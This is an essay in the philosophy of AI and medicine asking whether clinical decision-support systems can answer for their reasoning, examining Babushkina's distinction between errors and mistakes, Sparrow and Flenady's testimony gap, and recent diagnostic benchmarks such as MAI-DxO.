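# Whether AI decision-support systems can bear the responsibility of a reasoner

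## What a reasoner answers for, and what a decision-support system does

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a classification, score, recommendation or argument to use in a decision the person formally makes. Hospitals use such systems to read scans and suggest diagnoses, and lenders and employers use them to sort applications. When a person reaches a conclusion unaided, others may ask them to justify it, criticise their reasoning, and expect them to correct the conclusion if it turns out to be wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether a computer system can be subject to the same demands. They also disagree about whether, if it cannot, the people who build, deploy and use it can take on all of that responsibility.

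Suppose a man comes into hospital short of breath. A decision-support system reads his chest X-ray and notes, reports "pneumonia, 78%", recommends antibiotics and writes a three-sentence rationale: "The X-ray shows a shadow low in the right lung. The notes record a cough and a slight fever. Together these point to infection." The doctor reads the rationale, agrees and prescribes the antibiotics. But the man has heart failure, which antibiotics don't treat. The shadow was caused by fluid backing up from his weak heart.

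AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) describes an experiment in which clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states saw AI predictions and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was causing a patient's acute respiratory failure. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the same study (2023), systematically biased predictions cut the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations of the predictions did not reverse the loss.

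The wrong result for the man with heart failure does not by itself show that anyone reasoned badly. If the figure of 78% is accurate, 22 out of every 100 such patients have something other than pneumonia, so a careful doctor who treats them all for pneumonia will sometimes be wrong without being at fault. But suppose the notes also record swollen ankles and an earlier heart attack, and the rationale leaves both out. Then someone or something handled the evidence badly. The fault could lie with the doctor, who did not check, or with the hospital or the developer. It is much harder to say whether it could lie with the system.

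### Three demands on a reasoner

If a colleague asks "why pneumonia?", the doctor should give reasons for thinking the patient has pneumonia. "I had been up all night" explains the diagnosis but doesn't justify it. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, bases a theory of moral responsibility on this difference. It holds that people are responsible for whatever they could, in principle, sensibly be asked to justify. On this view, a short man isn't responsible for his height, because it makes no sense to ask him to justify it. A request for justification can make sense in principle even when no one is in a position to make it, and even when the person never consciously went through the reasons.

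A reasoner must also accept criticism. Smith gives the example of someone who fears spiders but sincerely denies that they are dangerous. To call this person irrational is to say that the judgement behind the fear conflicts with the denial, and that both need another look. Someone who tells the doctor "You ignored the ankles" is likewise saying that the doctor's judgement needs another look.

The criticism presupposes a standard, and Hofmann, in *The norm of reasoning*, argues that this standard is part of what reasoning is. Reasoning is correct when the conclusion is a proper response to sufficient reasons for it. Reasoning that falls short is still reasoning, much as a false belief is still a belief. In one of Hofmann's examples, a medical expert moves directly from a pattern on an X-ray to the belief that the patient probably has a certain condition. The starting point has to be a real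 reason, so a doctor who concludes "pneumonia" from misplaced trust in a system has reasoned incorrectly, even if the step itself is sensible. Hofmann allows that the step may still show a general competence at reasoning, which an observer can credit separately.

The last step is repair. The doctor withdraws the diagnosis, stops the antibiotics, treats the heart and, ideally, reads the notes next time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* surveys several theories that treat responsibility as this kind of conversation. In Michael McKenna's version, one person acts, another responds (with blame, for example), and the first then accounts for the act or apologises. On these theories, it is doubtful whether such an exchange should be directed at a party that cannot follow it.

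People easily confuse these demands with three other things, one of which is causation. The system's output helped cause the wrong prescription, but so did the X-ray machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that no one had reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it.

Legal liability also depends on things other than the quality of reasoning. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) reports that mock jurors in simulated malpractice trials sided with the patient more often when an AI system had contradicted the radiologist than when it had agreed. They sided with the patient 72.9% of the time over a brain bleed that the AI flagged and the radiologist missed, and 78.7% of the time over a missed lung cancer. The difference between contradiction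 and agreement proves little by itself, since overriding a correct warning may well be worse reasoning than missing something with no warning. Stronger evidence is that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist once they learned how often the AI was wrong, although the radiologist's reading was the same. Contracts can shift liability too. Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) describes an Alabama wrongful-death case over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Such an agreement can settle who pays, but it doesn't affect whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

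Answering for one's reasoning also differs from being morally to blame for harm. Suppose the man did have pneumonia, but the doctor had only guessed. The treatment works and no one suffers, but the doctor reasoned badly and a colleague could rightly object.

### Answerability, attributability and accountability

Philosophers often distinguish several kinds of responsibility. Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) covers the three named in its title, which apply differently to the doctor and to the system.

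A judgement is attributable to someone when it is their own and expresses what they value or believe. If the doctor studied the X-ray and came to think it showed infection, the diagnosis is attributable to the doctor. If the doctor clicked "accept" on the fortieth alert of a night shift, the diagnosis hardly expresses a view about this patient, though the click may express carelessness. The system's own trained parameters produced the figure of 78%, but it is disputed whether that figure expresses anything the system believes.

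Answerability means that others can properly ask for one's reasons, as they can with a doctor. If they ask a language model, they will get a fluent reply, but it is unclear whether they have demanded reasons from the model or only prompted it for more text.

Accountability means being properly open to blame, sanction or a duty to make amends. A hospital can discipline a doctor, and the doctor can apologise to the patient. The hospital can also switch off decision-support software, but that is no more a sanction than switching off a faulty heart monitor.

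Smith, whose paper is a reply to Shoemaker, thinks answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Smith argues for this partly through two of Shoemaker's examples about a husband. In one, he gives his wife carnations every anniversary although she dislikes them, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, he has affairs, and she attacks him with a golf club. Shoemaker thinks the examples involve two kinds of responsibility, but Smith thinks they involve the same kind and that one failure is much more serious than the other. If Shoemaker is right, an AI system might be answerable for a diagnosis even though sanctions and amends make no sense for it. On Smith's view, a system couldn't be answerable in this limited way, because anything morally answerable is already open to moral criticism for the norms it breaks.

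Smith also argues that attribution alone is not enough to establish responsibility. A severe compulsion may explain much of what a person does, but most people would still not hold the person responsible for it. Likewise, an engineer might trace the 78% to a skew in the training data, which would explain the output but leave open whether the system answers for it.

A reasoner's responsibility is closest to answerability. Repair somewhat resembles accountability, but retracting a bad diagnosis involves less than making amends to the patient for it.

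### What the systems put out

The simplest systems are classifiers, which produce a label and a score. The model in *Artificial intelligence for detecting acute heart failure on chest CT* checks scans of breathless patients for signs of heart failure. At its preset threshold, it identified 89% of patients who had the condition and correctly ruled it out in 89% of those who did not. A chart can accompany the score, using arrows to show how much each feature raised or lowered it. The chart shows how the score was calculated but gives no argument that any of those features is good evidence.

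Other systems rank the options. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 22 physicians in Japan worked through 16 written cases, half of them with an AI-generated list of the ten most likely diagnoses. The list omitted the correct diagnosis in eight of the 16 cases. With a list like this, the doctor still has to compare the diagnoses and notice when the right one is missing.

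US law assumes that the doctor does that work. Some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) gives as one condition that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not rely primarily on it. Software that analyses X-rays does not qualify. The CITI Program, a training organisation, lists typical examples from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance: drug-interaction alerts, order sets that follow guidelines, and prioritised lists of diagnoses or treatments. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the FDA also eased enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. A doctor who is given only one recommendation must supply any alternatives to compare it with.

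Language models can also give arguments for their advice. *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure* tested four AI systems on patients whom a hospital treated between July and November 2025. On a balanced set of cases, their accuracy in identifying heart failure ranged from 69.0% for DeepSeek to 86.5% for ChatGPT Plus. Models have improved since. In late 2026, a good one can read the X-ray and the notes, argue for a diagnosis, answer objections, and change its conclusion when the doctor mentions the ankles. It can therefore produce all the outward signs of meeting the three demands.

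Agents go further and act, so one might order the next test or start the prescription itself. Bettelheim reports that autonomous AI is taking on more important medical tasks with less direct oversight, and that experts worry about triage systems misjudging how serious a case is without the attending doctor knowing. "Decision support" no longer describes such a system well, since the person who formally decides may never have considered the question.

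### The two questions

Can the system bear the responsibility of a reasoner? And if it cannot, can people bear all of it?

A slide that circulates widely online says "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer "must never make a management decision". It reportedly comes from a 1979 internal IBM training course, according to *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025). A Twitter user seems to have been the first to share it online, in February 2017, and lost the original in a flood in 2019. IBM's archivist searched for the presentation but could not find it.

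The slide's argument omits a step, that only someone accountable may decide. The philosopher Trystan Goetze supplies it in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA. A loan applicant can challenge a human adviser's reasoning and get errors corrected, and a supervisor or regulator can punish misconduct. Goetze holds that none of this is possible with a computer, partly because it can only take in the kinds of input its designers planned for. That was a fair description of loan-scoring software, but a language model will accept an objection such as "what about the ankles?" and revise its answer. Goetze also points out that it is hard to see what good it does to blame a computer, and this still applies to language models.

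A 2026 forum post, *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, explains why the matter has become harder. Until recently, anything that could reason could also answer for its reasoning, so no one had reason to ask whether the two abilities were separate. People tested for responsibility by asking for reasons. Language models can give reasons, so that test is no longer as informative. One commenter replied that these models plainly cannot be responsible, because they cannot make amends or suffer penalties, no one can rely on their testimony, and they do not persist as a coherent thing. The poster agreed, and asked why researchers then write that a model "thinks" or "wants". The reply was that this is a useful metaphor, like the legs of a table.

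The amends and penalties on the commenter's list concern accountability, and a model that cannot pay a fine might still be properly criticized for overlooking the ankles. Reliable testimony and a lasting self bear more directly on whether it can answer for a claim. Models may also lack some of these things because of how companies currently build and run them, which could change.

On the second question, the slide seems to permit decision support, since the computer advises and an accountable human decides. Babushkina describes AI as a sort of "epistemic plug" in human decision-making and looks at responsibility from the side of the person who decides. But the doctor may not know what the AI's advice was based on. Responsibility could instead fall on several parties. An issue brief from the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, gives doctors, developers and healthcare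 organisations distinct responsibilities for clinical AI, as Vaidya reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026). But these shares may not cover all the responsibility for a harm. The developer never met the man, the hospital's managers never saw his X-ray, and the doctor saw a rationale that left out the ankles. Some philosophers conclude that there is a responsibility gap, meaning a harmful outcome for which neither the machine nor any person can fairly be held responsible.

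The main positions answer the two questions as follows.

| Position | Can the system bear this responsibility? | Can people bear all of it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems err but cannot make mistakes | No. Its output can differ from the correct result, but a mistake takes someone who was trying to get it right | Leaves this open |
| Giving reasons requires someone who can be held to them | No. No one stands behind the system's statements as their speaker | Only where a person takes on the duty to defend the output |
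| Computation lacks meaning, ownership or feeling of its own | No | Leaves this open |
| An AI system could qualify as a responsible reasoner | Yes in principle, if it recognises reasons and changes its judgement because of them | They might not have to |
| The people who deploy a system carry all the responsibility | No | Yes |
| Part of the responsibility reaches no one | No | No |

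## The view that AI systems err but cannot make mistakes

On one view, an AI system can give a wrong diagnosis but cannot make a mistake. The philosopher Dina Babushkina (2022) defends this view in *Are we justified attributing a mistake in diagnosis to an AI diagnostic system?* by distinguishing errors from mistakes. An error is any gap between a result and the correct result, while a mistake is a failure by someone who was trying to get it right. If a system labels the breathless man's X-ray "pneumonia" when he has heart failure, the label is an error, and the doctor who accepts it without reading about his swollen ankles has made a mistake.

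The distinction between mistakes and errors determines how people may respond. They may blame someone for a mistake, correct the belief behind it and perhaps punish the person, whereas an error in a tool calls for repair, recalibration or a warning to its users. So if AI systems can only err, telling one that it reasoned badly makes no more sense than telling a thermometer the same thing.

### Three conditions for a mistake

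Babushkina's first condition for a mistake is that the agent aims at a correct judgement and fails to reach it. Her example is a man who believes that an acquaintance stole his wallet, when he left it at home. He is mistaken only if he sincerely meant to get the facts right. If he had known where the wallet was, he would have been lying, and if he hadn't cared whether he was right, he would have been bullshitting. A man who is sincerely mistaken can change his mind and clear the acquaintance when someone points out the truth.

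To make a mistake, an agent must also be able to depart from the procedure that guarantees the correct result. Babushkina compares an agent without this ability to a hamster in a wheel, which can't turn left or right. Someone who can only follow the correct procedure will always be right. If the result is still wrong, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps with a third party who changed the conditions.

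Finally, the agent must have been free to reason differently. Suppose a hypnotist planted the man's belief about the stolen wallet, and he neither knew this nor could have resisted it. Babushkina would excuse him for this false belief because he had no control over forming it.

In her view, a tool meets none of these conditions. It has no beliefs, so it can't aim at true ones. It also can't depart from the way it works, and nobody would want it to, since a good tool is predictable. When a tool errs, the explanation is a faulty device or a person's mistake. A blood-pressure monitor may give a wrong reading because its battery is low. A hospital may misapply an AI model by running it on patients unlike those in its training data, or the programmer may have validated the model badly.

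Babushkina still thinks AI errors can be harmful. It is notoriously hard to explain how a neural network reached its output, and a network can quickly repeat the same error across a huge number of cases.

### What goes wrong when people blame the tool

On Babushkina's account, a responsible professional prevents what harm they can, limits what they can't prevent, admits what they did wrong, repairs the damage and stops it from happening again. All of this requires someone to take responsibility for the mistake. If a hospital tells the man's family that "the AI got it wrong", it blames something that did no wrong and can do none of these things, and it draws attention away from the doctor who should have checked the notes. Babushkina says this leaves a "blame vacuum", a term she takes from earlier work.

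Babushkina expects that doctors who feel shut out of a decision, or who believe that the algorithm knows best, will easily stop feeling responsible for it. They may also be tempted to call a misdiagnosis an accident. But an accident is a harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, so a doctor who ignored the available information about how these systems work and where they fail can't use that excuse. She therefore wants professionals to have a duty to understand a system's limits before relying on it.

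These are good reasons for hospitals not to use software to avoid blame, but they don't show that software can't make mistakes. Blaming one party doesn't have to reduce the blame on another. If a junior doctor misreads an X-ray and a senior doctor signs the report without reading it, both have made mistakes, and the junior's doesn't make the senior's less serious. Likewise, if an AI system could make a mistake, the doctor's own mistake could be just as serious. The case against attributing mistakes to AI has to rest on the three conditions or on Babushkina's second argument.

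### Π and Ω

In the second argument, Babushkina assumes for the sake of argument that an AI system is more than a tool. Anyone who believes this still has to say what more it is and show that its calculations amount to diagnosis, with nothing important lost. She tests the latter claim with a thought experiment about a traveller, T, who can move between possible worlds and who has chest pain, fatigue and trouble breathing.

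In one world T sees a diagnostician called Π, a human who has altered her brain to compute exactly as an image-recognition network does. Two other people prepare her work. A labeller, Λ, sorts a large collection of images under names such as "condition x", "condition y" and "condition w", and tells no one how. A technician, K, who doesn't know what the images show, then builds a filter for comparing new images with the collection. K starts with roughly random guesses about how much each feature should count, checks them against Λ's labels, and adjusts them gradually until the images match. This corresponds to training a neural network by backpropagation.

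Π receives the sealed filter and T's X-ray, but she doesn't know that the image is an X-ray or that it shows lungs. She measures the colour of each tiny segment, averages the values over larger areas and compares the resulting map with K's patterns. She reports that the image is 10% similar to the pattern for condition x, 40% to that for y and 50% to that for w. She never meets T or hears about the chest pain. She consults no colleagues and isn't allowed to use any other method. Her judgement turns out to be wrong.

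Whether Π failed depends on what she was doing, and Babushkina considers three meanings of "pattern recognition". If it means finding any similarity at all, Π can't fail, because everything resembles everything else at some level of abstraction. If it means matching the image to patterns that someone has already fixed, Π can produce a bad match, but the fault lies in the filter or the labelled images, which she neither made nor can inspect. If it means solving a problem, in this case T's question "What is wrong with me?", it requires thinking up possible causes, deciding which to pursue and testing them, whereas Π only compared colours.

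Babushkina distinguishes two standards of success. The external standard compares Π's result with what an observer hoped to get from her, the name of T's illness. The internal standard compares it with the task she was carrying out. A result can fully meet the internal standard and still fail the external one. For example, "50% similar to K's pattern for condition w" may be perfectly accurate even if T has never had condition w. Babushkina holds that the internal standard limits what anyone can reasonably expect by the external one. By the internal standard, Π did not give T a wrong answer, because she never tried to answer T.

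In the other world T sees Ω (omega), who diagnoses according to the best practice in the medical literature. Ω asks how the symptoms began and what illnesses run in the family, and checks body systems that seem unrelated to the complaint. She examines T's body. If the cause is still unclear, she forms a hypothesis, orders tests and interprets them in light of everything else she knows about T. She can discuss the case with colleagues and ask T more questions. She aims to explain the symptoms by their cause, so that T can recover or at least understand and cope with the illness.

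A doctor can fail to diagnose a patient correctly. Sometimes this is nobody's fault, because medicine doesn't yet know the disease. But if she overlooks a symptom or misreads a test, the mistake is hers. If an AI system replaced her, the patient would lose someone to hold responsible. The system would also tend to miss unusual illnesses that fit none of its patterns, and the patient's own goals, such as relief from a chronic itch, might never come up.

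That patients would be worse off with Π is a reason not to hand diagnosis over to image classifiers, but it doesn't establish who or what is responsible for a bad match. Babushkina concedes that if Π also did K's job, Π would control the filter, and a bad match might be Π's own failure, provided that the labels were correct and the images resembled T's case. She adds that this would apply to a real system only if someone had first shown that the system is more than a tool. In real systems, training and use shape the same network, so the division between K and Π is partly a product of the story.

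Still, the main point about Π is persuasive. A laboratory technician who correctly measures a blood sample hasn't misdiagnosed the patient, whatever the doctor concludes. Similarly, if a system's only task is to compare images, nobody should describe its output as a failed attempt at diagnosis. How far this point applies to AI systems depends on whether they are like Π.

### Do the conditions hold?

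The requirement of a guaranteed path is hard to reconcile with medicine. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which physicians reached a correct or nearly correct emergency-room diagnosis in 55% of cases, and an OpenAI model in 67%. Emergency-room doctors have little time and limited information, and no known procedure would have brought either figure to 100%. The first patients with a new disease are an even clearer case. BMJ's *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021) says that physicians who misdiagnosed the first Covid-19 patients made no mistake, since there was no knowledge to misapply.

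Taken literally, the condition excuses too many people. If making a mistake requires leaving a path that guarantees the right answer, nobody can make one where no such path exists. But a doctor who ignores swollen ankles has made a mistake, even though reading the notes would not have guaranteed the right diagnosis. Babushkina calls a mistake in diagnosis preventable when one could reasonably expect any properly trained professional to have got the diagnosis right. The condition could draw on this definition and require only that the agent be able to fall short of competent practice. That fits doctors much better, but it no longer separates them from every machine, because a system that can ask about swollen ankles but sometimes doesn't also falls short of competent practice.

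The liberty condition has the opposite problem, since it may excuse everyone. If the state of the doctor's brain and the events of that night fixed every step of the doctor's thinking, the doctor was no more free to reach a different diagnosis than the hypnotised man was to form a different belief. Many philosophers would reply that liberty doesn't require an undetermined brain. They would say the doctor was free because noticing the ankles would have changed the diagnosis, whereas no evidence about the wallet would have changed the hypnotised man's belief. But if liberty depends on responding to reasons, a language model that changes its diagnosis when someone mentions the ankles at least appears to have some liberty too. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, but randomness wouldn't give a model or a doctor control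 over a judgement.

It is also doubtful that mistakes require liberty. Most people would say that the hypnotised man is mistaken about his wallet, but that blaming him would be unfair. One can still ask him why he holds this belief and tell him that he should give it up. Liberty seems to matter more for blame and punishment than for the demands that a reasoner justify its beliefs, accept criticism and correct its mistakes.

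The condition about aim is easier to defend. Without it, every wrong output of every device would be a mistake. It also makes criticism worthwhile, because a person who wanted the right answer has a reason to listen. Yet Babushkina mostly assumes that AI systems lack such an aim. She counts them as tools because they are technologies, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees. That is reasonable for a blood-pressure monitor. But when a system appears to pursue an answer, the two sides dispute whether it has an aim, and classing it as a tool doesn't settle that. Some philosophers would say that it can't have one because its states mean nothing to the system itself (they lack "intrinsic intentionality"), but that is a separate argument.

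### A system that asks questions

Π has only an image. Newer systems can take a history and order tests, and *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of how well they do this. The Microsoft researchers published an updated version of the paper in *Science* in October 2026.

The researchers took 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published between 2017 and 2025. In each, the diagnostician starts with two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order specific tests or give a final diagnosis, which it can do only once. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and releases findings only in response to specific requests. If the diagnostician orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because replying "not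 available" would hint that the diagnostician was on the wrong track. Another model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. The researchers also add up what the visits and tests would have cost.

Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper model's replies and flagged eight as possibly problematic, none of which revealed the diagnosis. Their scores agreed well with the judging model's, and where the scores differed, the physicians usually found the model too strict.

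Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates it after each finding. Another picks the tests that best tell those diagnoses apart. A third plays devil's advocate, looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposing tests that could prove it wrong. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks for consistency.

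In the 2026 results, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly. Park Jeong-min (2026), in *Better than doctors*, a report for the Korean outlet iNews24, writes that general physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and the internet. On a second set of cases, from US emergency admissions, the system diagnosed 80% correctly and physicians 47%.

One case from the 2025 version illustrates these numbers. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, given only a short prompt, fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. When the same model ran inside MAI-DxO, it considered a toxin from within the hospital in the first round. It asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and the simulated patient admitted drinking it. A blood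 test confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

The comparison with physicians is less impressive than it looks because the doctors were generalists, who would normally refer such cases to specialists. In the 2025 version, all 304 patients had a real disease, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a healthy person with a disease. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that a simulation also can't establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft will next test the system in Boston, where it will help sort patients in emergency waiting rooms, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*.

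Other studies fill some of these gaps. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Satalkin, 2026) compared a system called Doctorina with eight physicians on 150 synthetic primary-care consultations. Doctorina gave the reference diagnosis as its first choice in 82% of cases, and the physicians did so in 57%. In a study with no comparison group, a Google system took histories from 98 real patients (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026). The physicians watching never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six.

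### Which premises survive

These results count most heavily against the claim that AI diagnosis only matches patterns to labels. Babushkina says that Π can't search for hypotheses, has no access to the symptoms and can't test a first guess. A system like MAI-DxO does all of these things in some form. By the internal standard, too, it's hard to describe its task without mentioning the patient's illness. Saying that its real task is to predict text, because the training of language models begins that way, would be like saying that the doctor's task is the firing of neurons. That description would leave out nearly everything that made the hand-sanitiser case come out differently the second time.

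A defender of Babushkina could point out that Microsoft's researchers wrote the five roles and decided that the system should look for contrary evidence, much as K decided what Π's filter would pick out. This objection has some merit, because o3 went wrong in the sanitiser case without the roles. But across all the cases in the 2025 version, o3 was right 78.6% of the time with the short prompt and 81.9% with the standard panel, so the model already had most of the ability to ask useful questions. Medical schools also teach their students to look for contrary evidence, and nobody thinks this makes the students' diagnoses the school's.

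Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study that gives Babushkina better support. In 2025, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, presented 29 standard cases in stages to 21 general-purpose language models. The models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the other conditions that might explain the symptoms. A model that reaches the right diagnosis without surveying the alternatives well may be recognising a familiar kind of case, which is closer to what Π does. Those models are now about a year old or more, and they received the case material instead of having to ask for it, but the finding is still a reason not to infer from a high score that a model uses Ω's whole method.

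The concern about patients' goals also remains. The Microsoft test scores the diagnosis and the bill, but not whether the patient understood the explanation or whether the system looked into what was bothering the patient most. The system's inability to perform a physical examination matters less, because a specialist who gives advice by telephone also relies on findings that someone else collects.

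None of the studies tests whether a system aims at the truth. They show that it does many of the things a person does when diagnosing a patient, but a system with no aims might do the same things. The studies also don't address the last part of Babushkina's definition of owning a mistake, which ties ownership to the obligations that come with professional competence. A doctor takes on those obligations by entering the profession, and a system doesn't acquire them by scoring well on a benchmark.

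Suppose a system of this newer kind asks about the man's ankles, learns that they are swollen, and settles on pneumonia anyway. Babushkina could still call this an error rather than a mistake. But she could no longer explain it, as she does with Π, by saying that the system was doing a different task. She would have to hold that the system isn't trying to do anything, and the story about a woman who compares colours does not support that claim.

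## The view that giving reasons requires someone who can be held to them

Even if the hospital's system really does try to find the right diagnosis, some philosophers would deny that its rationale gives the doctor reasons, because no one can hold the system to its output. A colleague who tells the doctor "It's pneumonia" takes on a duty to defend the diagnosis. On this view, words that nobody has a duty to defend are not a claim, however well they read.

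The idea comes from Robert Brandom, an American philosopher of language. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) turn it into an argument about AI in *The Testimony Gap*.

### Commitments and entitlements

In Brandom's account, to assert something is to commit oneself to its being true and to accept a duty to give reasons for it if asked. Speakers who can give those reasons are entitled to the claim, while those who can't are still committed to it but ought to withdraw it. Everyone in the conversation keeps track of what the others are committed to and which of those commitments they are entitled to. Brandom calls this "deontic scorekeeping" ("deontic" means concerning duties and permissions).

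Suppose a plumber holds up a pipe and says "This is copper." Her listeners can now hold her to whatever follows from that, for example that the pipe conducts electricity. Her claim also rules out others, such as that the pipe is made wholly of aluminium. If she later says that too, she has made two claims that cannot both be true. She is able to make both claims, but doing so is wrong, and she loses her entitlement to both until she gives one up.

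Other people can rely on her entitlement too. An electrician who takes her word may keep the pipe away from live wires. If someone asks why, "The plumber told me it's copper" is a good answer, and anyone who doubts it can ask her.

Brandom thinks these relations also give the word "copper" its meaning. People understand the word when they know what calling something copper commits them to and what it excludes, and they don't also need an inner picture of copper. Philosophers call this theory inferentialism. The consequences of a claim include actions. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old walks confidently into a room and announces "The house is on fire", but doesn't think to grab a favourite toy and run. Brandom concludes that the child doesn't grasp what the words mean.

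Nobody can acquire this kind of standing alone. A woman may think she is good at chess, but she has the status of a good player only if the players she respects agree. Likewise, speakers are entitled to their claims only within a group whose members recognise one another's right to object.

Brandom's best-known example is a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" reliably when it sees something red. A person who says the same words on the same occasions is committed to the thing being coloured and can't also call it green, while the parrot is committed to nothing. Brandom compares the parrot to a measuring instrument that labels red things without describing them.

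Sparrow and Flenady acknowledge that a language model does more than the parrot, since it will readily add that red things are coloured and not green. But they argue that its grasp of these connections does not extend to action, because ChatGPT can't stop when a light turns red and no one can hold it responsible if it fails to. The point about stopping is weaker now that driving software stops at red lights and agents built on language models act on what they write. Their reply therefore depends mainly on the point about responsibility.

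### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. To assert something is to perform an act for which one is responsible.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines do not assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. An output that is not testimony gives no one a reason for belief by itself.
5. So a machine's output can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for it.

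Sparrow and Flenady support the claim that machines can't be responsible mainly by appealing to how widely other philosophers accept it. Sparrow has a separate argument based on remorse and punishment, but Sparrow and Flenady say that readers may reject that argument and still accept the claim on other grounds.

If Sparrow and Flenady are right, people who rely on an AI system face a testimony gap, because they treat its output as though someone had told them something when no speaker is answerable for it. On their view, the output is worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for it. They compare this with the responsibility gap, where harm occurs and no one can fairly answer for it, and suggest that the two may be the same gap. They give the example of an army whose AI system only supplies lists of targets, while soldiers routinely attack everything on the lists. That would be no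 better than letting the system fire, because the machine would still "decide" who dies by "telling" people that someone is a target.

They think philosophers have overlooked the testimony gap because someone has almost always vouched for the machine already. The doctor who seems to trust a machine is really relying on the engineers who tested it and the hospital managers who approved it.

### What a voucher takes on

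A person who vouches for an AI system's output takes on the duty to defend it as their own claim. When a doctor reads "pneumonia, 78%" and writes "pneumonia" in the patient's notes, the hospital can ask the doctor about that claim. People can also vouch for a system in general, as a manufacturer or regulator does by declaring it reliable.

Sparrow and Flenady borrow a distinction from the philosopher John McDowell between justifying a claim and excusing oneself for having made it. If a colleague questions a diagnosis that a doctor took from an AI system, answering "the system said so" is at most an excuse. To justify the diagnosis, the doctor would have to give reasons for relying on the system, such as its record with similar patients.

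They add that the voucher can never discharge this duty, though they don't mean that no answer could ever be good enough. If a radiologist had told the doctor about the shadow on the lung, the doctor could have sent the colleague to the radiologist, who would then have had to answer. A system can't take over the duty in this way, so every new question comes back to the doctor.

Sparrow and Flenady argue that only someone with the right position and qualifications can vouch for a system, which usually includes having a record of sound judgement that other people recognise. This person doesn't always have to explain how the system works, and long observation of its results may be enough. People outside the technical team also have a say. Suppose the police use software to predict crime, and its outputs lead them to arrest more members of a minority that they have long over-policed. An expert's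 assurance that the software is "reliable" doesn't settle whether the police should keep using it, because the community also has to judge what they do with the outputs.

Sometimes people simply assign the duty to someone. For example, a hospital could make its doctors responsible for every output of a system they have no way to check. Sparrow and Flenady count this as a possible injustice, since the doctors would answer for claims they never made and perhaps couldn't have defended.

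Even good vouching only plasters over the gap, as they put it. Their model is the common law, where judges develop the rules case by case. A judge who departs from precedent must justify this to later judges, who may overturn the decision. Similarly, a profession may accept a system's outputs for years and then find that doing so was irresponsible.

This last argument proves too much. Doctors bled patients with fevers for centuries on the word of respected colleagues, and the profession later decided that it had been wrong to trust them. If the possibility of such a reversal leaves a gap when people rely on machines, it also leaves one when they rely on human experts. Machines differ in that someone who vouches for a machine's claim has no speaker to pass questions on to.

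### Blame and answering for a claim

"Responsible" may not mean the same thing throughout the argument. In Brandom's theory of assertion, speakers are responsible for defending what they say. But when philosophers agree that machines aren't responsible, they are mostly thinking about harm. Among the writers Sparrow and Flenady quote as evidence of this consensus, Carissa Véliz writes about whom to blame when algorithms "cause moral havoc", and Joanna Bryson about who is at fault for damage that a tool causes.

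A person can have one of these kinds of responsibility without another. A six-year-old isn't a full moral agent, and no court would punish her. Yet if she says the dog is in the garden, her father can ask how she knows, and she can answer that she saw it or take the claim back. An adult incapable of remorse can still tell the police which way a car went, and can be wrong about it.

Philosophers of reasoning also use "responsible" in this narrower way. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses Paul Boghossian's account of inference, on which a person who draws a conclusion must take the premises to support it. Taking premises to support a conclusion is something people do, so they can be responsible for doing it poorly, even if no one is harmed.

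Sparrow and Flenady would resist the separation. They point out that people feel ashamed of missing an obvious detail, that others may stop consulting them, and that professional bodies punish the worst errors. This shows that bad reasoning sometimes deserves a moral response, but not that only those who can be punished can be asked for reasons.

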